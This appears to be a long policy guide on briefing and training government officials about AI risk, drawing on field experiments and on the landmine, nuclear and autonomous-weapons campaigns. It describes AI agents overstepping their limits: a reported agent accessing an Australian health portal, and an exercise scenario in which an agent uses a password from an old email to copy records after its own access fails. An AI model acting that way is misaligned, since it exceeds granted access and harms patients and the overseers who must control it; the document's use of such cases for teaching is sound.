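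The sample is large but selective. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey. The survey was only in English. Of the 714 respondents who worked in low- and middle-income countries, 60% were in China or India, and fewer than 300 were in all the other countries combined.

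An adviser can't honestly tell a minister that AI researchers see extinction as the main danger. Nor can the adviser say that researchers have turned against the technology, since 87% of those surveyed thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In a briefing, the adviser could fairly write, "Few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry, but in one survey the typical researcher put its chance at about one in twenty."

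### Incidents as openings

News can get attention that years of argument did not. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no worldwide Google search interest in "AI regulation" through the open letters and summits of 2023. Interest rose in August 2025, after reports that a 16-year-old in California had taken his own life following conversations with a chatbot. Hatz and colleagues found that support for regulating AI among the local US officials was higher in 2023 than in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and that a majority of Republicans came to support it. Neither finding is conclusive, because search volume fluctuates with the news and Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes.

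In 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and a parliamentary hearing followed. Health ministries in other countries may run similar portals, so the case could interest them more than any forecast. It is easy to overstate, because "access" can mean anything from reaching a login page to reading patients' records, and the agent may have been following an instruction or going beyond one. A briefing should rely on the hearing record and claim only what the witnesses established.

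A hearing in Canberra does not show that anyone in Suva or Accra noticed. To find out, an adviser can ask a ministry whether it checked its own portals or wrote to a supplier in the following month. The adviser can ask the same about any other incident of 2026. If the ministry did nothing, the adviser should also ask whether it had heard of the case.

Incidents also distort judgement, because people tend to think an event is common if they can easily recall an example. Honest briefers therefore say how common such cases are or, more often, that nobody knows.

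### A model two-page briefing

The outline below is for a communications ministry in Ghana and covers one risk. The first five parts go on page one because some readers will stop there.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Title | Cloned voices in mobile money fraud |
| Request | Ask every mobile money operator this month to start recording complaints in which the caller sounded like someone the victim knew. Collect the figures after six months. |
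| The risk | A caller who sounds like a relative describes an emergency and asks for money. Software can now imitate a voice. |
| Source | Segun and colleagues report that fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. They cite a 2025 study of Ghana's online fraud networks. |
| What we don't know | We have no count of these cases. Victims may also be unable to tell a cloned voice from a good mimic. |
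| Why this ministry | It already deals with the operators, and asking for figures needs no new law. |
| Cost | One letter, some of the operators' staff time, and a few days of analysis. |
| Likely objection | Operators may fear bad publicity. The ministry could publish only the national total. |
| Next decision | If the figures show a serious problem, consider a short delay on first payments to a new number. If they don't, stop collecting them. |
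| Who we are | Names, a telephone number, and who paid for this briefing. |

The request would produce the number missing from the briefing, so the ministry can agree to the request without first accepting that the problem is large. A local official should check the line on why this ministry should act, because the central bank, rather than the ministry, may supervise mobile money.

A message about loss of control can have the same structure but a different recipient. A permanent mission could add one sentence to its statement at the Dialogue in May 2027, asking developers to tell a government when their agents have entered its systems without permission. The message would cite the Panel's finding that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and would include the uncertainty about how often they fail to do so outside tests.

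### Signs of a failing message

Exaggeration is the easiest fault to spot because the numbers are implausible. Segun and colleagues repeat a report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in three months. That is more than nine million a day, too many to be a count of people harmed, and an official who works this out may doubt the rest of the document. Predictions of near-certain doom can raise the same doubts in anyone who knows that researchers disagree.

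Officials may not see how foreign examples apply to their own countries. A well-known study found that facial recognition software had an error rate of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. Segun and colleagues cite it but note that none of those systems were built in Africa. An official may find this shocking and still see no connection to the cameras her own police use. A small test of those cameras on local photographs would be harder to dismiss. If she keeps asking whether something has happened in her country, the adviser should give a local case or admit that there isn't one.

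When a briefing doesn't ask for anything, the most common sign is a pleasant meeting in which the official says the subject is fascinating, thanks the adviser and asks to stay in touch. The adviser can check by asking the official what she will tell her minister. If she retells the story but names nothing for the ministry to do, the briefing probably made no request, or made one her office can't carry out.

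## Teaching officials: briefings, courses and exercises

An official may accept everything in a two-page briefing and still not know what to do when a supplier's AI system fails. Advisers therefore also teach officials, in formats ranging from a two-hour meeting to a long placement abroad. The best evidence on whether teaching works comes from field experiments, in which researchers teach a randomly chosen group of officials and compare them with the rest. Only a few of these experiments concern AI, and none of the experiments described below taught officials about loss of control.

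### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

In late 2016, a non-partisan association of municipalities held a convention in Brazil's capital for newly elected mayors. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 of them. The researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random, to a session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor spent half an hour on one policy, sending letters that remind people to pay their taxes. She presented the results of trials, including one in Peru where simple letters had raised compliance by 10%, and showed a template letter. The mayors then had 15 minutes for questions and left with a printed summary.

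The session drew 37.9% of the invited mayors. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls and reached someone in 81% of them. Attending the session raised the use of reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%.

That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from about zero to 21 points. It also applies only to mayors who attended. Since fewer than four in ten did, an invitation raised adoption by roughly 0.379 × 10.3 = 3.9 points, and the organisers had to invite about 26 mayors to get one more town to send letters. Those mayors were already at the convention, so an adviser who has to arrange a separate meeting can expect to spend much more for each result.

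Hjort and colleagues think the evidence persuaded the officials, but they acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. If so, a bad recommendation from the same instructor might have worked too.

In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then use lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to buy the result of a real study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their guess roughly a third of the way to the study's figure, although about a quarter of officials did not move at all. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but no more to studies from Colombia and Jamaica than to American ones.

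### How officials weigh a new result

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people respond to evidence. They surveyed policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers at development bank workshops in cities including Lagos, Dakar and Mexico City. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, then assigned them again after seeing a new result.

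Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result. Variance measures how spread out the possibilities are. An imprecise study has a larger variance, which makes *k* smaller, so it should move people less. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 4 points and a study finds 10. If her belief and the study result have the same variance, *k* is ½ and her new estimate should be 7. If the study result has three times the variance of her belief, *k* is ¼ and her new estimate should be 5.5.

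The participants didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and they changed their expectations more in response to good news than bad. As a result, they could end up expecting an effect almost 10% larger than they would by following the rule, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

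Only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the main workshops completed the survey, mainly because they had time for it only during breaks. The preference for good news is also in some doubt, because Hjort and colleagues looked for it among the Brazilian officials and did not find it. Both studies found that officials paid too little attention to how much data was behind a result. Giving the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval helped, so "the developer ran this test 40 times" is probably better on a slide than a margin of error.

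### A demanding course in Pakistan

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested a much longer form of teaching. Their participants, whom they call deputy ministers, were just entering Pakistan's senior civil service through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year. Each participant was assigned by lottery either a textbook on telling cause from coincidence or a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two essays and presented their ideas at a workshop. The best essays won vouchers, and the work counted for 5% of the requirements for graduating from their academy.

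Later the officials had to choose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building computer labs in schools. They read a summary of a trial that had found long-run benefits from deworming, then chose again. Among those who had studied the textbook, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The group with the self-help book did not respond to the evidence. The rise is hard to explain as a wish to please the researchers, who had suggested choosing the computer labs.

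The result comes from a single intake at one academy and concerns a choice made in an exercise. The draft is also inconsistent about how many people dropped out, reporting "essentially no attrition" in one place and roughly ten percent in another. The registration of the research, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer's *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2022), dates from over a year after the draft, so it can't show that they chose these outcomes in advance. An effect of this size should be replicated elsewhere before anyone builds a programme on it.

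### Experiments that concern AI

The trial closest to AI safety also took place in Pakistan. For *AI Education as State Capacity* (2024), Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned senior civil servants to workshops on AI. The training affected their attitudes to adopting AI and how much money they put into digitisation. The researchers also randomly assigned some officials to what they call AI fairness activism, which reduced willingness to adopt AI and funding for digitisation. Citizens' ratings of the officials' work, particularly on land disputes, rose with the AI training and fell with the fairness activism.

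The same three researchers had registered a similar plan in *Training Policymakers in AI* (2021). Over two days in November 2021, 300 deputy ministers would receive training on AI's benefits, training on its harms, or no training. The 2024 paper probably grew out of this plan, although the design changed.

The result concerns fairness rather than loss of control, but it is still a warning that teaching officials about a harm can make them less keen on AI in general. The public may then lose a service it valued, for example if an official abandons digital land records out of general unease. Cancelling a project is sometimes right, as when a system wrongly denies people benefits. Each lesson on a risk should therefore include a particular safeguard, so that officials have an option besides buying nothing.

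Getting officials to attend is a separate problem. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They measured engagement as clicking a link, or registering for a webinar and attending it. Compared with emails about the think tank itself, those with expert information raised engagement by 28% and those with a story by 34%. However, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story therefore seems a reasonable choice for an invitation, but a later request for policy support needs more than a story.

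*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments on making remote risks feel real. They dealt with science funding and satellite security, and aimed for 300 participants per group. Some participants worked through scenarios that an AI system had personalised for them, some read a scenario written by an expert, and some used the same system for something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The personalised scenarios made distant policy risks feel closer. The participants were online volunteers, and in one experiment they first received a warning about serious medical content. An adviser should think hard before trying anything like this on a minister. A scenario about the minister's office can make a risk concrete without involving their family.

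### Null results and unfinished trials

Michelle Rao, however, compared governments' spending on programmes with evaluations of those programmes and found no association between a country's accumulated evidence and its spending. Larger, more surprising or statistically stronger results were not associated with bigger spending increases either, but evaluations completed within four years did predict spending. These findings are correlational, unlike those from the experiment with the mayors, but they cover the expensive decisions that experiment left out.

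*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (The People Lab, 2024) examined whether governments went on to use interventions they had tested in trials. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a communication the government already sent out, which made adoption more likely than creating a new one. Neither the size of the effect nor the government's capacity significantly predicted adoption. A paragraph on AI safety added to an existing procurement form is therefore likely to outlast a new AI safety form.

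Bad news can also make officials less willing to run tests. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, policymakers who learned that a popular programme did not work accepted the finding but then wanted fewer experiments. A ministry that has just found a fault in its new chatbot might react the same way, and a course should prepare officials for that temptation.

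Two newer trials could add to this. De Silva et al. (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, registered a study of whether an AI platform helps Sri Lankan officials use research. Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2024), in *AI at the World Bank*, registered one on how policymakers engage with evidence about AI's effect on productivity. Both are about AI's usefulness, so even strong results would offer little guidance on how to teach its risks.

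### What carries over to AI risk

In a World Bank (2025) presentation, Vivalt said that evidence-based policy needs evidence, the ability to interpret it, and the willingness and capacity to act on it. The session in Brasília provided evidence, and the course in Pakistan taught participants how to interpret it. The willingness and capacity to act were largely in place already, because a Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters without asking anyone. A diplomat in New York, by contrast, usually can't commit her government to anything without instructions.

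The mayors also heard about a policy that was cheap, uncontroversial and ready to use. No such policy for loss of control has a tested effect. A teacher can still offer officials something ready to use, such as a draft letter to a supplier or a draft sentence for a statement at the Dialogue. But it would be dishonest to present it as confidently as the mayors' policy, because nobody has measured how much such a letter reduces the risk.

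Graduates of the course in Pakistan were willing to spend far more public money on randomised trials than the other group, and about half as much on correlational data. That preference is sound for tax letters or deworming, but no one can run a trial of a catastrophe, so an official who has learned to trust only trials may dismiss AI safety altogether. Teaching about rare dangers therefore needs material from other fields, such as aviation. At an AI safety meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained that regulators use research, testing and simulation to set the distance between aircraft on a runway, rather than waiting for data from collisions.

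The experiments also suggest whom to invite. Senior policymakers often lack time to read research and rely on briefings from more junior staff, as Vivalt and Coville point out. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) focuses on local government employees because they often design and run the programmes. In Brazil, tax officials' beliefs changed even though only their mayor had been invited, so knowledge can also pass from senior officials to their staff. A ministry that can spare two people should probably send the minister's adviser and the person who writes the contracts.

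Officials also need a reason to seek out evidence. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes research in Ethiopia in which giving civil servants an incentive to gather evidence before a decision significantly reduced errors in their beliefs. Ministers can create a mild version of that incentive by asking, for each AI contract they receive, who tested the system.

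### The formats in use

**Briefings.** On 5 February 2026, ambassadors and senior diplomats met for two hours at the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, to discuss the Panel and the Dialogue. Senior diplomats from Kenya, South Korea and the UK co-hosted the meeting, according to the foundation's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). One of them, Jihoon Cha, became a co-chair of the next Dialogue eight months later. The summary is about five pages long and gives no cost, list of countries or evaluation. The meeting included two panels and a discussion of the negotiations, which is probably too much to absorb in a morning, whereas the 45 minutes in Brasília covered a single policy.

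Courses give officials time to practise. The government training school in Brazil's Federal District runs a 20-hour course in five classes, and *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) links it to higher productivity in two government cases. The course is open to the district's own civil servants, and Brazil is not among the 118 states in the zero row, but a small state could copy the format. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, and DiploFoundation, a non-profit that teaches diplomats, both teach online, so a small mission would not have to pay for flights. Before enrolling anyone, a mission should check how many hours of an AI course deal with AI's risks.

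Exercises require officials to make decisions, whereas many workshops stop at listing risks, which is easy. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) draws on eight workshops about AI chatbot companions, in which 45 AI practitioners came up with 244 distinct risks. Each workshop had four to seven people, lasted an hour and 45 minutes, and produced about 30 risks. Officials might produce fewer, but a ministry with a list of 30 risks still doesn't know which to act on. The World Bank's Sangbu Kim has recommended a more technical exercise, in which countries with little capacity work with large technology companies on mock attacks and learn how to defend themselves.

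**Fellowships and secondments.** A fellowship or secondment takes an official out of her office for weeks or months. *Foreign Training of Government Officers and Public Sector Capacity in Pakistan* examines donor-funded training abroad through interviews with 102 officers, and describes the benefits as largely contested. Interviews can show what officers valued but are a poor test of whether an office worked better afterwards. If one of a mission's four diplomats takes a six-month fellowship, the mission loses an eighth of its diplomatic staff time for the year. Seconding an adviser to the mission avoids that loss.

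**Convenings.** Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes founded AI Safety Connect, an event series that meets about every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, lists Finland, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada and Brazil as governments that took part in the September 2025 meeting. None is among the 118. Others may have been in the audience, but the article gives no attendance figures, costs or evaluation. The digital ministers of Singapore and Malaysia spoke at the New Delhi meeting. Miailhe said there that the organisation also builds capacity and holds trust-building exercises, some behind closed doors, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Those smaller sessions are probably more useful to a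 less-involved state than the panels.

| Format | When to choose it | What to ask the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The official hasn't heard of the risk, or has a decision due this month | What one thing should she do afterwards? |
| Course | She will handle AI contracts or rules for at least a year | How many hours are about risk, and will she work on a real file? |
| Exercise | Several offices would have to act together | Who wrote the scenario, and how does it end? |
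| Fellowship | The office can cover her absence and will have her back | Who does her job meanwhile? |
| Convening | She needs contacts or allies | Which states like hers came last time? |

### Learning to use AI and learning its risks

Many courses with "AI" in the title teach officials how to use AI. In the Brazilian course, one of the five classes covers limits and risks, and the others cover applications, writing prompts, AI platforms and public service. That balance may suit the course's purpose, because staff who use chatbots every day need to know how to write a prompt. The accompanying guidance also tells them to stop the provider from training its models on their conversations.

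A course on AI risk should teach officials to ask a supplier for test results, spot what is missing from them, and say which office would act if the system failed. Learning to use a chatbot well doesn't teach these skills. A funder who counts "officials trained in AI" will combine courses on risk with courses on using chatbots, and could report great success in a country where no official has learned to question a supplier.

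Training in using AI and training in AI safety can share a timetable. A ministry that wants help using AI may accept a session on contracts as part of that training, while a separate course on catastrophic risk would attract only people who already worry about such risks. The organiser should label the session accurately.

### A half-day exercise

This exercise is for five to seven officials at one table, takes four hours and needs no computers. The country in the scenario is imaginary, but each official represents their own office, because the aim is to find out who could act. The roles are the health ministry, the data protection regulator, the police cybercrime unit, the foreign ministry and the government's press office. A colleague of the facilitator plays the foreign AI company, using a card that lists what the company knows and what it would rather not share.

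| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Introduction | The facilitator explains what an AI agent is, what the Panel found about agents and instructions, and what nobody knows. |
| 9:20 | Roles | Each official writes down what her office could order someone to do today, and under which law. |
| 9:35 | First decision | Overnight, an automated visitor used a clinic's password to open thousands of pages on the national health insurance portal. Should the government close the portal, and who decides? |
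| 10:20 | Second decision | A foreign developer says the visitor was its AI agent, working for a local billing firm. It offers a summary of what the agent did, but not the full log. What should the government demand, and on what authority? |
| 11:05 | Break | The facilitator compares the laws that officials named with the real ones. |
| 11:20 | Third decision | A neighbouring state reports the same thing, and a newspaper has the story. What does the government tell the public, and what does it ask its mission in New York to do? |
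| 12:00 | Debrief | The group learns what the agent did and goes back over its decisions. |
| 12:45 | Next steps | Each official writes down one thing she will do within two weeks. |

The scenario has two possible endings. In one, somebody at the billing firm told the agent to copy every record it could find. In the other, nobody gave that instruction, but the agent's own access had failed and it used a password it found in an old email to finish the job. The facilitator chooses the ending beforehand by tossing a coin and keeps it secret until the debrief, so officials face a possible crime and a possible loss of control at the same time, as they well might in a real incident. Some decisions, such as saving the log, are right in both cases. Others depend on the ending, because the police would question the firm in the first case, while in the second the regulator would want to know whether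 the developer's other customers are at risk.

The first decision also lets officials practise acting without certainty. Before any discussion, each official writes down how likely she thinks it is that someone is stealing records, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone's answer. The facilitator then gives two invented figures. Closing the portal for a day would cost $50,000, and leaving it open during a theft would cost $500,000. If closing it prevents the whole loss, closing is cheaper on average whenever the chance of theft is above 50,000 ÷ 500,000, or 10%. An official who says 20% and one who says 70% should therefore both vote to close, even though they disagree widely about how likely a theft is. If closing would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and by the first official's estimate the two choices cost the same on average.

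This is a simplification, since some patients might miss treatment and money is a poor measure of that harm. It helps the group see which disagreements it has to settle before it can act. Officials will face the same question with frontier AI, where experts' estimates differ far more.

The debrief should begin with the laws, because exercises of this kind tend to reveal gaps there. If three people each thought that another office could demand the log, the group has found a gap it can fix. The facilitator then asks what each office would have needed in place the week before. The answers might be a telephone number at the developer, or a clause on access to logs in the portal's contracts. The facilitator hands out drafts of that clause and of a letter to suppliers, to make the two-week promises easier to keep.

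Real suppliers should not attend the exercise, even as observers, because an official won't admit that she has no legal power when a company she may have to confront is listening. A permanent mission can run a two-hour version of the exercise that starts with the third decision and ends with a draft paragraph for the Dialogue.

### Who should teach

Officials care a great deal about whether advice is local. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes that would raise school enrolment. They would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if it had evidence from their own country. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points.

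This is compatible with the Brazilian finding that officials gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than American ones, because Colombia is also a foreign country to a Brazilian mayor. Advisers often assume that an example from Kenya will impress an official in Ghana more than one from Australia, and these results give little support for that. The same doubt doesn't apply to a Ghanaian teacher using a Ghanaian example. The organisers in Brasília used a local instructor and kept foreign researchers out of the room.

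A local teacher can be wrong, and because officials prefer local teachers, her mistakes do more harm. Most less-involved states also have few specialists in frontier AI. An outside specialist can spend a few days preparing a lecturer from a national university, who then teaches the course and answers questions for years afterwards. The specialist can join by video to answer technical questions.

Companies often teach officials for free. Pakistan's IT ministry, a national technology fund and Alibaba Cloud have started a programme for senior officials, with a curriculum that includes governance. MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector* describes it as a way to speed up AI adoption across government. Alibaba Cloud sells the services that officials would adopt, so its teaching deserves the same caution as a supplier's comments on a draft policy. A company's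 engineers can reasonably explain its product and answer questions, provided that someone else sets the curriculum and writes the exercises.

Advocacy groups have interests too. Digital Watch's account of the New Delhi meeting lists among the sponsors the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and an investment firm founded by the panel's moderator, Eileen Donahoe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was on the panel and called for a slowdown in the race between leading laboratories. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of those laboratories, so his interests are mixed. The organisers thanked their sponsors openly, which is good practice, but an official who came to learn what experts think would have heard from people the funders had helped to bring together.

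An article on the Brazilian experiment, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), warns that many people with an agenda may try to persuade local officials with selective evidence. People who teach AI safety may do this too. To guard against it, they can name their funders, leave their slides behind so that officials can show them to someone else, and pay someone who disagrees with the course to read it before it starts.

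### Presenting expert disagreement

Participants at the UN Foundation's meeting discussed how the Panel should deal with disputes among scientists. They saw a danger in claiming too little, which leads to paralysis, and in claiming too much. They advised the Panel to make disagreements explicit and explain the assumptions behind them.

A teacher discussing whether AI agents will follow instructions could start with a fact that experts on both sides accept, that some systems have broken their safety instructions in tests. The experts disagree about what this means outside tests. One assumes that companies will give agents more access faster than they can fix such faults, so that a rare failure eventually does great damage. Another assumes that developers will find and correct most faults while the stakes are still low. Reports of incidents outside the laboratory would help to show which of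 them is right. Both could therefore support a rule requiring developers to report incidents, and an official can back it without deciding between them.

Pairing one alarmed expert with one calm expert can be unfair, because the audience may conclude that the field is evenly split. The teacher should say how common each view is and how good the survey behind that figure was. If officials do change their views more in response to good news than to bad, as Vivalt and Coville found, the teacher should present reassuring and alarming results in the same format, with the number of tests or people behind each.

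Forecasts of AI's benefits need the same care. The summary of the UN Foundation's meeting follows its advice on uncertainty immediately with an estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but gives no source or range. A finance official is more likely to remember that figure than anything else in the document, so a teacher who repeats it should be ready to explain where it came from.

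## Building a coalition of states: landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

A well-briefed official can improve her own government's contracts and statements, but she needs support from other governments to change an international text. Since the early 1990s, three campaigns have united large groups of states against weapons that most of those states did not make. The landmine campaign won a treaty within about five years. The nuclear campaign also won one, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. The campaign on autonomous weapons has won large majorities at the UN every year since 2023 but still has no treaty.

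### Landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Some of them cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, so they could bring figures from the field to officials. In 1991, for example, two human rights groups estimated that one in 236 Cambodians was an amputee. Survivors also lobbied delegates in person.

Governments first addressed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the weapons convention), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed on tighter rules for mines but no ban. Canada then invited sympathetic states to Ottawa. On 5 October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody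 had yet negotiated.

A small core group of governments, including Austria, Canada, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa, did most of the planning and drafting. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted by more than 150 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, among other changes, and gave up when the others refused. The conference adopted the treaty without a vote on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December.

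Officials in smaller states learned about landmines at meetings in their own regions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held regional seminars, including one in Harare and one in Manila in 1997, and African governments held their own conference in South Africa that May. Defence ministries needed to know whether a ban would take a useful weapon away from their armies. The ICRC had commissioned a study of past wars, which found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. Officials could take this finding to generals who might not have been moved by photographs of injured children.

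States that join the Mine Ban Treaty have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear their minefields. Together they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Mozambique, once among the most heavily mined countries, declared in 2015 that it had cleared every known minefield.

The treaty's effect on other states is harder to establish. The United States stayed out, but for decades it hardly used antipersonnel mines and paid more than any other country to clear them. International trade in them almost stopped, though the treaty was not the only cause, since the US had already restricted exports in 1992. Russia, also outside the treaty, has laid mines widely in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the US agreed to supply some to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their withdrawal in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.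 Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) describes landmines and cluster munitions as "practically outlawed worldwide", which was an overstatement even then.

### Nuclear weapons

Diplomats had long discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, the idea that a state avoids attack by threatening to retaliate. States with nuclear weapons were the obvious experts on that subject. From 2010 the ICRC and a group of governments asked instead what a nuclear explosion would do to people and who could help them afterwards. A health official from any country could contribute to that discussion.

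Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on these questions.

| Conference | Date | States taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | March 2013 | about 127 |
| Nayarit, Mexico | February 2014 | 146 |
| Vienna | December 2014 | 158 |

Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki testified, and relief agencies explained that they could not cope with the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. Scientists presented models in which a regional nuclear war cooled the climate and ruined harvests in countries far from the fighting. This gave delegates from poor food-importing countries a reason to see the risk as their own. Organisers also paid travel costs for some delegates from poorer countries, so that specialists from the capital could attend alongside resident diplomats.

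After Vienna, Austria circulated a pledge to work for a legal prohibition, and 127 states endorsed it. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations. Costa Rica's ambassador chaired the talks. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

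Although 122 states voted for the text, nine years later, at the end of 2026, the treaty had only 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Ratifying a treaty takes longer than voting for its text because it requires a legal review, usually a parliamentary vote, and an official who keeps pressing for it.

The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains that states that joined the treaty may not develop, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, let another state deploy them on their territory, or help anyone else do these things. Most had already promised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire such weapons, so they gave up little. The newer duties are to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and to clean up contaminated land.

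Those duties matter most in countries with test sites. Kazakhstan, which endured more than 450 nuclear tests, chaired the parties' meeting in March 2025. *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (The Astana Times, 2025) reports that the country's deputy foreign minister hoped the parties would agree on ways to help victims, perhaps through an international trust fund. In December 2026 the parties postponed the fund but agreed on a UN programme to match affected communities with offers of help. That is modest progress for victims almost six years after the treaty took effect, but earlier arms control talks had mostly ignored them.

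### Whether the ban changed the states with the bomb

Sceptics say that the treaty has not removed a single warhead, and the record contains no evidence that it has. All nine states that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted the 2026 review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. More than 12,000 warheads remain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving those weapons without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) reports that the world total is rising for the first time in decades.

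Nobody can show that the ban caused this, since wars and rivalries are a much simpler explanation. But the figures are evidence against any claim that a large majority at the UN restrains the states that have the weapons. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that it was the 33rd year in a row that the Assembly had supported such a text.

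Supporters reply that the treaty works through stigma. They argue that a legal ban gradually makes banks, voters and allied governments less willing to be associated with a weapon. The landmine treaty is their best precedent, because the United States changed its behaviour for a long time without joining.

Supporters also claim some early results. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the 2026 conference had influenced Britain and France. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims that same week. Parke said both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because test veterans and victims had been campaigning for decades before the treaty existed. Even if she is right, these changes affect how the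 two governments treat victims, not their nuclear arsenals.

Stigma also takes time to develop, and it may take decades to find out whether the supporters are right. Campaigners against nuclear weapons can perhaps wait that long, but decades would be too late for someone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years.

### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Not all of them use AI. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, launched in 2013, and governments began discussing these weapons under the weapons convention the next year. At the convention's review in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the consensus rule again let a few states block it.

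Supporters then took the question to regions and to New York. In October 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. Regional meetings followed:

- In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for a binding treaty.
- Caribbean states adopted a declaration of their own in Trinidad and Tobago that September.
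- The Philippines hosted a meeting for the Indo-Pacific in December.
- West African states met in Sierra Leone in April 2024 and issued the Freetown Communiqué.

Later that April, Austria held a conference in Vienna that was open to every state.

A regional declaration is particularly useful to a small mission. A diplomat whose capital has sent no instructions can cite a text her government has already accepted, without seeming to follow a campaign group or a European ministry. The meeting that adopts the declaration also gives a minister in the host country a reason to learn the subject. But no one seems to have measured what officials knew before and after these meetings.

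In 2023 a cross-regional group of states drafted the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and consulted other states in Geneva and New York, according to Stop Killer Robots. Each year the First Committee votes on the draft, then the full Assembly votes. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
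| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution in committee.

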